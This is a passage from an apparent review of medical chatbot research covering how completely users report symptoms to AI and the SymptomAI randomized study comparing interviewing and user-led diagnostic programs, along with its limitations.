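The relationship was weak for level of care and absent for relevant conditions. The slopes also depend on how widely the scores vary, so they are not correlations. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated users chose the right level of care either every time or never, and such extreme scores tend to flatten the line. The margins of error are also wide because there were only ten scenarios per model.

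People may also tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor. According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), people give poorer descriptions of their symptoms to an AI than to medical professionals. A deletion rate measured in doctors' consultations may therefore be too low for a chatbot.

### Real users with their own symptoms

Participants in Bean and colleagues' study acted out written scenarios. *SymptomAI* reports on 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States who described their own symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five programs, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One program let the user guide the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

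Top-5 accuracy was 27.57% higher on average with the interviewing programs. It was 77.5% for the two that followed the standard questions of a medical history and 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the assignment was random and all five programs used the same model, the study is good evidence that asking questions recovers information users would otherwise leave out.

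Clinicians also read 517 of the conversations and wrote their own lists of diagnoses. The program was about as accurate as the clinicians when they were confident and significantly more accurate when they were neutral or unsure, which the researchers interpret as robustness to limited information. However, the clinicians could not ask their own questions, which might have resolved some of their doubts. The correct diagnoses came from users' reports of what a healthcare provider had told them, and only 1,228 users supplied one.

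The study scored the programs' lists of diagnoses and did not test what users concluded from them, so it shows how to reduce the first loss in Bean and colleagues' experiment but not the second. A user given five possible diagnoses still has to decide which to act on, and Bean and colleagues' participants chose poorly when they had about two to choose from.
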